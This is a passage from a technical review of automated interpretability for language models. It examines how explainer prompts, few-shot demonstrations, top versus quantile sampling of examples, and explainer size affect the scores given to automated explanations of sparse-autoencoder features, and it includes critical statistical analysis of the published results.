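# How prompts, example sampling and model size affect automated explanations of language-model features

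## How a feature gets an automated explanation and a score

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the parts of another language model, the subject model, respond to. An explainer, usually a larger language model, reads passages on which one part of the subject model is active and writes a short explanation of what the passages have in common. A scorer then uses the explanation to predict where that part will be active in other text, and the explanation's score measures how good those predictions are. One model often does both jobs, and a person can replace the explainer.

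The most obvious part of the subject model to explain is a neuron, a single unit that takes an activation value on every token (a word or piece of a word). Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them well. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

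A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to get around this problem. It approximates x, the vector of the subject model's internal activity at a token, as the sum b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ. Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on that token. An SAE usually has many more features than x has entries, but its training or design keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) bases most of its results on an SAE with 131,000 features, of which between 30 and 66 are active on an average token, depending on the layer. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one describable thing, but 131,000 features are too many to read through by hand, so they automate the explanations.

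### Origins

The procedure began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran text excerpts through GPT-2 XL, picked those that activated a neuron most strongly, and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each. GPT-4 wrote an explanation and then, in a separate step, used only that explanation to estimate how active the neuron would be on each token of unseen excerpts. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, according to OpenAI, though more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8.

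Later accounts disagree about how many excerpts GPT-4 saw. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which worked from OpenAI's released code, gives five. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives twenty. The excerpts may have been selected in two stages, which could explain the difference. A similar protocol in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) collects the twenty fragments with the highest activations and passes five of them to GPT-4.

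Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to SAE features and changed how examples were selected. They worried that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only the strongest examples, but show several meanings at lower activations. They therefore divided each feature's activation range into intervals and showed examples from every interval to Claude 2. A full set had 49 examples: ten from the top interval, two from each of twelve other intervals, five chosen at random, and ten in which the top tokens appeared in other contexts. Claude then predicted activations on sixty separate examples.

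The intervals were of equal width in activation value. Later papers often describe this as sampling across quantiles, but quantiles hold equal numbers of examples. Weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, so equal-width intervals give the strong ones a larger share of the sample than quantiles would.

### The pipeline, step by step

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their version with a feature that is active in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". To find such passages, they ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, through the subject model in stretches of 256 tokens and recorded every non-zero activation. The choice of corpus and stretch length determines which features can get an explanation at all. In their SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9b, 15% of the features in an average layer never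 fired on this sample. This fell to 5% with stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE. With text closer to the SAE's training data, it was 1% even with 256-token stretches.

The researcher then chooses which passages to show the explainer. Bills and colleagues used top sampling, which takes only the passages with the highest activations. Quantile sampling takes equal numbers from each band of the non-zero activations, and random sampling draws from all passages on which the feature is active. The researcher also sets the number and length of the passages. Paulo and colleagues show 40 passages of 32 tokens each, and they expect to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text.

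The explainer's prompt has to show which tokens activate the feature. Bills and colleagues listed every token with its activation strength. In a July 2024 blog post, the open-source research group EleutherAI instead left the text in its natural form and put double angle brackets around the active tokens, optionally marking only those above some fraction of the passage's maximum activation. Paulo and colleagues use the same brackets and list the activation strengths after each passage. *FADE*, an evaluation framework by Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), includes an explainer prompt that uses one kind of bracket for weak activations and another for strong ones.

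Besides the passages, the prompt contains instructions, usually a few worked examples for other features (few-shot demonstrations), and sometimes a request to reason in steps before answering. Paulo and colleagues instruct the explainer to give one concise description and not to list alternatives. The FADE prompt lets the explainer reply that it found no concept. The explainer (Llama 3.1 70b) described the example feature as marking prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. The wording of the prompt, the passages and the size of the explainer can all change the description.

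Last, the scorer receives the explanation and a set of new passages without their activations. For the example feature, the active passages are mixed with others about frozen pizzas and kindergarten. EleutherAI treats the explanation as a classifier that can be too broad or too narrow. It illustrates this with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it catches many inactive passages along with all the active ones. "Stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the cases with "won't".

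The researcher's choice of inactive passages determines whether a test can catch the first error. Passages drawn at random from a large corpus seldom contain "stop", so the broad explanation loses almost no points. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest taking inactive passages from similar features, but their standard test uses random ones.

### What each score measures

Paulo and colleagues mainly use detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, which they compare with the older simulation score. FADE adds scores for clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness.

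| Score | Task | Measure | Value for an uninformative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The scorer labels whole passages as active or inactive | Accuracy | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | The scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the activating ones | Accuracy | 0.5 |
| Simulation | The scorer predicts an activation for every token | Correlation with the real activations | 0 |
| Embedding | An embedding model compares the explanation with each passage | AUROC | 0.5 |
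| Clarity | A model writes texts from the explanation, and the subject model reads them | Absolute Gini coefficient | About 0 |
| Responsiveness | A model rates natural passages for the concept in the explanation | Absolute Gini coefficient | About 0 |
| Purity | The same ratings as for responsiveness | Average precision | The share of concept passages among those rated |
| Faithfulness | The subject model writes text while researchers alter the feature | Largest gain in concept-related text | About 0 |

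In detection, the scorer sees five shuffled passages at a time and returns a one or a zero for each. Fuzzing uses the same format, but the scorer judges marked tokens within each passage. EleutherAI made the incorrect fuzzing items by taking active passages and marking tokens on which the feature was inactive. The number of marked tokens matched the average number of active tokens in a passage. An explanation that names the right words but not the right context can therefore do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. When a test has unequal numbers of active and inactive items, researchers use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scorer's accuracy on active items and its accuracy on inactive items.

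Simulation scores an explanation by the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations, pooled over all tokens of all test passages. A typical feature is inactive on nearly all random text, so the usual test set mixes top-activating passages with random ones. Bricken and colleagues instead tested across the activation range and used Spearman's rank correlation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 70b would cost about $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation and $588 with detection.

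The embedding score uses a small model of 400 million parameters, in place of the usual scorer, to turn the explanation and the passages into vectors. The similarity between the explanation's vector and a passage's vector is the prediction for that passage. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage is closer to the explanation than a randomly chosen inactive one.

Papers can use the same name for different measures. For example, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) computes detection and fuzzing scores as areas under a curve rather than as accuracies, so a 0.75 there does not mean the same thing as a 0.75 in the work of Paulo and colleagues.

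Paulo and colleagues checked the chance levels by giving the scorer random explanations. The median score was 0.51 for detection, fuzzing and embedding, and −0.02 for simulation. Chance is not always the right baseline, though. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Most of the active passages in these runs are 17-token windows centered on the strongest token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using any explanation, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same items.

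The website does not keep the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. When the marks on inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule still reached 0.880. These results do not show that the scorers took the shortcut, and the scorers rarely followed it in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. The baseline of Paulo and colleagues also suggests that scorers did not benefit from the marks alone, at least in that set-up, because a scorer that did should have stayed well above 0.5 with a random explanation.

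FADE uses separate measures for questions that a single accuracy figure combines. To measure clarity, the evaluating model (FADE's name for the scorer) writes texts that express the explanation, and the subject model processes them along with ordinary text. If p is the share of pairs of one written and one ordinary text in which the written text activates the feature more, clarity is |2p − 1|, which is 1 when the two groups' activations do not overlap. A low value means that someone who had only the explanation could not reliably write text that activates the feature.

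Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural passages. The evaluating model rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and FADE discards the ambiguous 1s. Purity uses the same ratings to measure how far the strong activations belong to the concept alone. It is calculated as average precision. FADE ranks the passages from highest to lowest activation, computes the share of concept passages so far each time it reaches another concept passage, and averages those shares. A feature that responds to its concept and also to three unrelated ones can score high on responsiveness but low on purity.

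Faithfulness measures how the feature affects what the subject model writes. Puri and colleagues multiply the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50, let the subject model continue 50 passages for 30 tokens each, and have the evaluating model rate the continuations. The score is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), where R₀ is the share of concept-related continuations with the feature set to zero and R is the highest share at any factor. Because R is the highest of several shares, noise alone can lift the score slightly above 0. FADE runs this test only on features whose clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5.

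### Two test beds

Most of the controlled comparisons come from two sets of experiments. In one, Paulo and colleagues used a little over 500 features. The features for their tests of prompts, examples and models came from the 131,000-feature SAE on Gemma 2 9b, which reads the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model adds to. They scored every explanation on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution, and on 100 inactive ones. The default explainer and scorer was Llama 3.1 70b, compressed to 4-bit precision, and the explainer was given 40 examples. They changed one thing in each test and reported the median score with the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the scores. Human explanations and simulation scores cover only 100 features.

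This test weights each tenth of the activation distribution equally, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. An explanation that fits only the passages with the strongest activations loses points on the other nine tenths.

Puri and colleagues drew 1,000 random features from a single layer of each model or SAE they studied, mainly layer 20 of the small model Gemma 2 2b and of Gemma Scope, Google's published SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They used one part of the Pile, a large public corpus, to write explanations and another to test them. They gave the explainer sentences drawn at random from the 1,000 with the highest activations for the feature. This is still a form of top sampling, because those 1,000 are about 0.001% of the corpus. For responsiveness and purity, the evaluating model, GPT-4o mini, rated 500 sentences per feature, 50 from the top of the activation ranking and 450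 from lower bands.

### How large a difference has to be

Many of the differences in these experiments are one or two hundredths. Paulo and colleagues don't report how large a difference chance alone would produce, but the published spreads allow a rough estimate. Fuzzing scores in their default set-up have an interquartile range of 0.19 (from 0.67 to 0.86), which implies a standard deviation of 0.19/1.35, or about 0.14, if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped. The standard error of a median over 500 features is then about 1.25 × 0.14/√500, or 0.008. The standard error of the difference between two such medians is √2 times as large, or 0.011, if they are treated as coming from separate sets of features.

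Chance alone would therefore often produce a gap of 0.01, while a gap above 0.02 begins to suggest a real difference. Detection scores vary slightly more, so the gap to expect from chance rises from 0.01 to 0.013. It is closer to 0.02 for comparisons with the human explanations, which cover 100 features. The published medians are also rounded to two decimals, which can shift a difference by up to 0.01.

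Scoring the same features under both conditions makes the comparison more precise, because differences between easy and hard features cancel out. The gain depends on how closely each feature's two scores agree. Van der Ben and colleagues measured that agreement on a scale where 1 means all the variation comes from stable differences between features. For detection scores on the small model Pythia-160M, agreement was 0.75 when they changed only the explainer, enough for pairing the scores to roughly halve the standard error. It was 0.18 when they drew new example passages from the same corpus, and pairing would then reduce the standard error by only about a tenth. A paired test requires each feature's score, so medians and quartiles are not enough.

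The 0.011 reflects only the random variation in which features were sampled. A different corpus or a more capable scorer can shift all 500 scores together, and scoring more features would not reveal that shift.

FADE reports averages without any measure of spread, so we can only calculate an upper limit on the standard error. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of a difference between two averages over 1,000 features is at most about 0.022, and probably much less.

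## Controlled tests of the explainer prompt

The prompt is the easiest part of the pipeline to test in isolation. A researcher can give the explainer the same passages with a different layout or different instructions, then score both sets of explanations the same way. The earliest such experiment, from 2023, was on neurons and used models that are now far behind the best ones. It is still useful because it tested every prompt on both a weaker and a stronger explainer, which the main later tests on SAE features did not do.

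### Five layouts for the same neuron data

Lee and colleagues thought the prompt used by Bills and colleagues was hard to read. It listed each token with its activation, including zeros, so every sentence became a column of word fragments and numbers that took up about four times as many tokens as the text alone. Lee and colleagues wrote four alternative layouts and tested all five on neurons of GPT-2 XL. The few-shot demonstrations differed only in layout.

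Suppose that a neuron responds to words about retail and that one excerpt contains the phrase "several shops closed early". The five layouts would present it roughly like this:

| Layout | How the phrase appears | Average tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | several 0, shops 8, closed 0, early 0 (one pair per line) | 2,338 |
| Summary | several shops closed early. Active tokens: shops | 959 |
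| Highlight | several [shops] closed early | 886 |
| Highlight and summary | several [shops] closed early. Active tokens: shops | 1,032 |
| Highlight and summary with values | several [shops] closed early. Active tokens: shops 8 | 1,360 |

The four new layouts mark or list only tokens with activations at or above the 90th percentile. Lee and colleagues scored the explanations by simulation. They used a version of GPT-3.5 as the scorer because OpenAI's interface to GPT-4 did not return the token probabilities the method needs. Five of the researchers also rated explanations from 1 to 5 while looking at each neuron's activations, without knowing which layout had produced each explanation.

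| Layout | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 explaining | Simulation score, GPT-4 explaining | Human rating, GPT-3.5 explaining | Human rating, GPT-4 explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.172 | 0.175 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 0.212 | 0.174 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 0.189 | 0.174 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight and summary | 0.207 | 0.168 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Highlight and summary with values | 0.197 | 0.172 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

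With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, every new layout beat the original. The Summary layout's gain of 0.041 is about seven times its standard error. Raters also preferred the Summary layout, picking its explanation as the best of the five in 32.5% of cases, compared with 14.2% for the original. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the layouts did not differ significantly on either measure. Ratings above 4.2 on a five-point scale leave little room for differences, but the simulation scores have no such ceiling and varied just as little.

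The layouts differ in both information and readability, and the GPT-3.5 scores make it possible to roughly separate the two effects. According to Lee and colleagues, the layout with values contains the same information as the original but leaves the sentence intact. Switching to it accounts for 0.026 of the 0.041 gain. Removing the values added 0.009, and removing the brackets added 0.006. Lee and colleagues suggest that explainers struggle when the prompt is too complex. The evidence that readability helps is strong, but the case for leaving out values or brackets is weaker because each of those steps added only one or two standard errors.

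Two cheaper checks with GPT-3.5 gave mixed support. Lee and colleagues first used embedding similarity to compare explanations of 3,880 neurons with the ones OpenAI had published. The average similarity rose from 0.847 with the original layout to 0.880 with Summary. But GPT-4 had written the published explanations, so this check measures resemblance to GPT-4's descriptions, which may themselves be wrong. The second check avoided that problem by using 19 artificial neurons with known correct descriptions, but similarity rose only from 0.842 to 0.850, which could easily be chance.

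#### A bias in the choice of neurons

Lee and colleagues drew about half of the neurons in the simulation test from those whose published explanations had scored above 0.35, because they wanted neurons that a short description could fit. GPT-4 had written those explanations from the original layout.

A neuron's score depends partly on how describable the neuron is and partly on whether a particular prompt happened to produce a good description. The cutoff therefore included neurons that happened to suit the original layout and excluded neurons that only another layout would have explained well. In this group, the original layout scored highest with GPT-4, at 0.228 compared with 0.217 to 0.225 for the others. Lee and colleagues acknowledged this bias. The advantage disappeared on neurons drawn at random from each layer, where all five layouts scored between 0.119 and 0.124. Testing a new prompt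 only on SAE features that an older prompt had explained well would introduce the same bias.

#### Why GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4

Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 with the Summary layout reached a simulation score of 0.212, while GPT-4 never scored above 0.175. Human raters saw no such advantage for GPT-3.5. With the same layout, they rated GPT-3.5 at 4.31 and GPT-4 at 4.40.

GPT-3.5's lead over GPT-4 comes from the preselected neurons, where the Summary layout scored 0.293 with GPT-3.5 and 0.225 with GPT-4. On random neurons, the two models scored about the same, at 0.125 and 0.124. The samples differed, with 20 neurons per layer for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4, so the scores can't be compared neuron by neuron. Chance differences between the samples probably don't fully explain the gap, which is about ten times its standard error. The preselection doesn't explain it either, since it should have favored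 GPT-4.

Part of the explanation may be that the scorer, a model related to GPT-3.5, made better predictions from descriptions in GPT-3.5's style. Human readers would not share that advantage. It would also matter less on random neurons, since few descriptions of those predict much. Testing this would require running both explainers on the same neurons and scoring the results with a second, unrelated model. Until then, the scores are poor evidence that a good prompt can make a weak explainer outperform a strong one.

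### Activation values, reasoning steps and passage length

Paulo and colleagues started from a bracketed layout much like that of Lee and colleagues, so they tested smaller refinements. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70b, is also much stronger than GPT-3.5. In one test they removed the list of activation values that followed each passage. In another they used chain of thought, asking the explainer to reason in steps before answering. It had to list a few of the marked words and look for a pattern in them, then describe what the surrounding text had in common, and finally state a hypothesis.

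| Prompt | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets and activation values (default) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| No activation values | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The fuzzing and detection scores changed by at most 0.01, about what chance would produce with 500 features. Paulo and colleagues describe both additions as slightly helpful in an appendix, but chain of thought did not raise any of the three medians. It also made the explanations much slower to produce, and the researchers left it out of their main experiments.

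The drop in the embedding score from 0.68 to 0.65 is larger, at about twice its standard error, but it is still weak evidence of harm. The same paper elsewhere reports a score of 0.67 for the default prompt, which would shrink the drop to 0.02, and one result of this size among several comparisons is not unusual.

Passage length had little effect on the fuzzing score, which was 0.76 with the default 32 tokens and 0.74 or 0.75 with the other lengths. The embedding score varied more, from 0.65 to 0.70, so whether passage length appears to matter depends on which score is used. The test can't settle whether longer passages help with features that depend on distant text, because such features may be too rare among the 500 to affect the median much.

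Puri and colleagues also tested how to present activation strengths, but they compared a version with numbers to a version with brackets, rather than adding numbers to the brackets. In the numerical version, each sentence appears as plain text, followed by a list of its most active words with values from 0 to 10. This format is closer to the Summary layout of Lee and colleagues than to the original column of tokens, which did badly in 2023.

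| Subject of the explanations | Presentation | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2b neurons | Brackets | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2b neurons | Numbers | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | Brackets | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | Numbers | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Numbers did slightly better on five of the six comparisons and tied on the sixth. Puri and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier research. The differences of 0.02 and 0.03 are about as large as the upper limit on their standard error, so the effect may well be real.

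But the numbers may not have caused the improvement. The bracket prompt includes an instruction to focus exclusively on the active tokens and ignore the wider sentence unless absolutely necessary. The numerical prompt includes a request for "key themes and concepts" and a different worked example, about a choir in a church. It therefore gives more encouragement to describe the context, which alone could have improved the descriptions.

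### Demonstrations

Few-shot demonstrations had the largest effect of any prompt change on SAE features. Puri and colleagues kept the bracket layout and varied the number of demonstrations from zero to twenty.

| Demonstrations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
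| 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Going from no demonstrations to twenty raised clarity by 0.08, at least three and a half times its standard error, and most of that gain came with the first five demonstrations. Responsiveness rose by 0.05 and purity by 0.03. The cost of explaining 1,000 features rose from $2.13 to $5.09.

Faithfulness showed no trend. Small differences in this score mean little, because it ranges from 0.16 to 0.21 across the paper's experiments for what appears to be the same set-up, while the set-up's other three scores stay the same.

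Clarity may have improved most because it depends on how precise the description is. Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is explained only as "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because natural passages with high activations do mention belts. But a model given only the explanation will write about leather belts and fail to activate the feature. One demonstration in the prompt ends with the answer "Presence of the word 'all'", and examples like this may teach the explainer to name an exact word or phrase instead of a loose theme.

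If that is right, the content of the demonstrations should matter as well as their number. A set of only single-word features could push the explainer toward single-word answers, even for features that track a topic. The experiment can't separate the effect of content from the effect of number, because each larger set also contains new cases.

### Extra information about the feature

Researchers studying a feature often look at the output tokens it makes more likely, as well as the passages that activate it. To find these tokens, they multiply the feature's direction dᵢ by the subject model's unembedding matrix, which converts internal activity into a score for every possible next token, and take the tokens with the highest scores.

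In earlier experiments on SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama 3 8b, some of the researchers who later worked on the Gemma tests added these tokens to the explainer's prompt. They also tried activation values and chain of thought. None of these changes significantly improved detection or fuzzing scores. The explainer, Llama 3 70b, tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations. The researchers thought the cause might be the model's size or its reduced numerical precision.

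In one case from the same work, the promoted tokens did help. A feature was active on a dense set of unrelated words, which the explainer could not interpret. When the prompt also showed that the feature promotes gendered pronouns, the explainer added this to its explanation. Detection scores would reflect little of this improvement, because the scorer would have to predict from each passage whether the subject model was about to produce a gendered pronoun, which is much harder than checking whether the passage contains one.

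Results from Puri and colleagues suggest that this is a general limitation of the scores. As a baseline, they described each feature using only its ten most promoted tokens. These descriptions scored lower than ordinary explanations on clarity (0.38 compared with 0.57) but higher on faithfulness (0.29 compared with 0.21), the only measure of a feature's effects. The finding that promoted tokens don't help therefore applies to scores based on where a feature is active. Someone who wants to use features to change a model's behavior might still want to include the tokens.

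Extra information also did not help in a medical setting. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, explained 16,299 features of an SAE trained on MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Their explainer, GPT-4o, received only text, with a placeholder in place of each image. Since many features might depend on the image, they tried adding the "Findings" section of the radiologist's report, which describes what the X-ray shows.

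The researchers were surprised that this did not increase the number of interpretable features. There was plenty of room for improvement, since only 1.8% of features had a detection score (here F₁, an average of precision and recall) above 0.75 with their final prompt. The extra text may not have helped because it was often redundant. The researchers had trained the SAE on the findings as well as on the model's input, so many passages already contained part of the description. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about features that respond to an image before any description of it has appeared.

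Bouzid and colleagues also varied how much text the explainer saw after the active token. Showing the next 100 characters worked slightly better than showing none, 10 or 250. This is a little odd because MAIRA-2 processes text from left to right, so later words cannot affect an earlier activation. The FADE prompt includes an instruction not to rely on words after the active token. The following text may still help because it can complete a word that the tokenizer has split, and it shows what the model was about to write, which may be what the feature represents. In that case, the following text would provide some of the same information as a list of promoted tokens.

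### Prompts that ask for several hypotheses

All the methods so far prompt for one explanation and accept it as given. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-5 propose several hypotheses about a feature and test them. They told it to make specific claims, such as "English -tion suffixes" rather than "English words", and to include at least one hypothesis about what should leave the feature inactive. GPT-5 then wrote a test sentence for each hypothesis, the subject model processed it, and GPT-5 used the measured activation to accept, reject or revise the hypothesis. Finally, it combined the accepted hypotheses into one explanation.

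The tests can catch errors that rewording the original prompt would not reliably prevent. For example, one feature of the model Qwen3-4b had the explanation "English negative contractions using 'n't'", which presumably fitted the passages the explainer had seen. The test sentences with "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature at all, and GPT-5 narrowed the explanation to "can't".

Han and colleagues also varied the number of starting hypotheses. The average simulation score was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. They conclude that ten is the best compromise between quality and cost, but the scores are too close to support that conclusion. The main experiment covered ten features in each of four layers of three models, or 120 features. If simulation scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across features, which is a guess, the standard error of an average over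 all 120 would be 0.018, about as large as the difference between the lowest and highest averages. The paper also gives two different figures for the usual number of starting hypotheses, four in the description of the main experiment and ten in the discussion of this test.

The full procedure made a bigger difference. Han and colleagues compared it with Neuronpedia's single-explanation method, using GPT-5 and the same top passages for both. Averaged over the twelve layers, the simulation score rose from 0.64 to 0.71, and the share of newly written sentences that strongly activated the feature rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The second measure closely resembles the tests that GPT-5 runs while revising its hypotheses, so its larger gain is unsurprising. The two methods also differ in much more than the prompt, because the full procedure gives GPT-5 many more attempts and lets it experiment on the subject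 model.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) shows why the number of attempts needs its own control. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had a language model write one explanation in the usual way and then refine it up to four times in response to test results. They ranked all the versions on seven measures, including variants of detection and fuzzing. The original explanation ranked first for 37% of features with GPT-4o mini, 21% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that refinement consistently improves on the first explanation.

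However, a refined version has up to four chances to win, while the original has one. If all five versions were equally good, the original would win 20% of the time, which is almost exactly Gemini's result. Claude's 17% is 10 of 60 features, and chance would give 12. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than any single round of refinement. If the process stopped early for some features, there were fewer versions to compare and the chance rate would be above 20%, which would make the Gemini and Claude results somewhat more favorable to refinement. A fairer test would generate five explanations from the original prompt, without feedback, and compare the best of them with the best refined version.

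### When the prompt could change a comparison

None of these experiments changes only the wording of the instructions, so the effect of a simple rephrasing is unknown. Puri and colleagues' numerical prompt differs from their bracket prompt in instructions, worked examples and layout, and Paulo and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt adds new steps and a demonstration of them. The experiments also report averages over many features, which don't show how much one feature's explanation would change if the explainer answered the same prompt again. This variation matters a good deal to someone reading the explanation of a single feature, though little when comparing two SAEs.

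The best-supported pattern is that layout matters most when the explainer is weak. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the Summary layout gained 0.041 with GPT-3.5 and nothing with GPT-4, and the difference between those two effects is at least four times its standard error. The tiny effects with Llama 3.1 70b fit this pattern. Researchers who use a small explainer to save money should therefore take the most care over layout and be wary of comparing their results with explanations from a different prompt.

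Demonstrations may matter even with a strong explainer model. Such a model can interpret a badly laid-out list of activations, but without demonstrations it has to guess what sort of description the researcher wants. Puri and colleagues did not vary demonstrations and explainer strength together, so it is still unclear whether stronger explainers need fewer demonstrations.

When every feature gets the same prompt, a better prompt can raise all the scores without changing which SAE scores highest. It would change a conclusion only if it helped some kinds of features more than others. Puri and colleagues' comparison of brackets and numbers is a small test of this, because it covered both neurons and SAE features. Neurons led SAE features on clarity by 0.10 with brackets and 0.08 with numbers, while SAE features led on responsiveness by 0.04 and on purity by 0.08 with both formats. Demonstrations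 could affect the comparison between neurons and SAE features more, since they raised the clarity of SAE features by 0.08, nearly all of the neurons' lead. But Puri and colleagues varied demonstrations only for SAE features, and neurons might have gained just as much.

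## Controlled tests of which examples are shown, and how many

A feature may be active on thousands of passages, but researchers usually show the explainer between five and sixty. They have to decide how many passages to show, how strongly the feature should be active on them, and which corpus to take them from. These choices change explanations more than most of the prompt changes do, and which choice looks best depends heavily on the passages used for the test.

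### Top, random and quantile sampling

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples, with the same explainer and scorer each time.

| Sampling | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Top sampling scored lowest on fuzzing, by 0.03 or 0.04. That is roughly three times the standard error estimated earlier for such differences, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Top sampling also scored 0.02 lower on detection, but that is only about one and a half standard errors. Fuzzing scores fell about as much for features that were easy to explain as for difficult ones. Compared with quantile sampling, top sampling lowered the lower quartile from 0.69 to 0.64 and the upper quartile from 0.87 to 0.83.

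Random and quantile sampling scored almost the same, which is not surprising. Each tenth (decile) of the activation distribution holds the same number of activations, so a quantile sample of 40 passages takes four from each decile, and a random sample takes four from each on average. A random sample of 40 would miss the top decile only 1.5% of the time, but a random sample of ten would miss it 35% of the time. Quantile sampling should therefore have a clearer advantage when the prompt has room for only a few examples. Paulo and colleagues did not vary the sampling method and the number of examples together.

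The embedding score reverses the order, with top sampling ahead of random sampling by about three standard errors. This may be due to how the scores are calculated. In detection and fuzzing, the scorer must answer yes or no, and it will often reject a weakly active passage that only loosely fits a narrow explanation. The embedding score requires only that the active passage be closer to the explanation than inactive passages are, so a loose fit may be enough. Explanations from top examples also tend to be shorter and to name one theme, whereas an explanation that lists several uses may produce a vector that lies between them and is not very close to any. The embedding score agrees less well with human ratings than fuzzing does, so the reversal is weak evidence for top sampling.

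EleutherAI had tested a wider set of options in 2024, on SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama 3 8b. The researchers gave the explainer the top 10, 20 or 40 passages; 20 or 40 drawn from the top 200; 10, 20 or 40 drawn from all active passages; or a mixture of 20 from the top 200 and 20 from all active passages. Top passages again produced narrow explanations that did not hold for weaker activations. The researchers noted that explanations based on samples from all active passages should score higher because those samples come from the same distribution as the test passages.

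The same weakness appears in explanations of image models when people do the rating. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a crowdsourced study of 200 neurons, with 90 inputs per neuron and two raters per input. Explanation methods that used only the most strongly activating inputs tended to produce overly specific explanations that did not describe the lower activations. The result concerns neurons rather than SAE features, but it makes it less likely that the pattern occurs only when language models do the scoring.

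### Two features with opposite results

Although the median difference was 0.03, Paulo and colleagues describe two features for which the choice between top and random sampling made a much larger difference, in opposite directions.

| Feature | Explanation from | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Top examples | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | Random examples | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Top examples | 0.89 | 0.89 |
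| Food | Random examples | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For the "buffer" feature, the top passages were about things that separate or protect, such as physical barriers, chemical buffers and data buffers, and the explainer described that concept. Passages from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the explainer added these to its description. The feature seems to respond to the word's spelling at least as much as its meaning, which the top passages alone could not show.

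The detection scores show roughly how much the narrow explanation missed. Half the passages in the standard test are inactive, so if the scorer correctly rejected all of them, an overall accuracy of 0.74 means it recognized only 48% of the active ones.

The explainer did better on the food feature when it was shown top examples. From those, it described passages about food or events involving food, often with mentions of leftovers. From random examples, it wrote a vague description of words near prepositions, articles and terms for possession or quantity. That description scored only slightly above chance.

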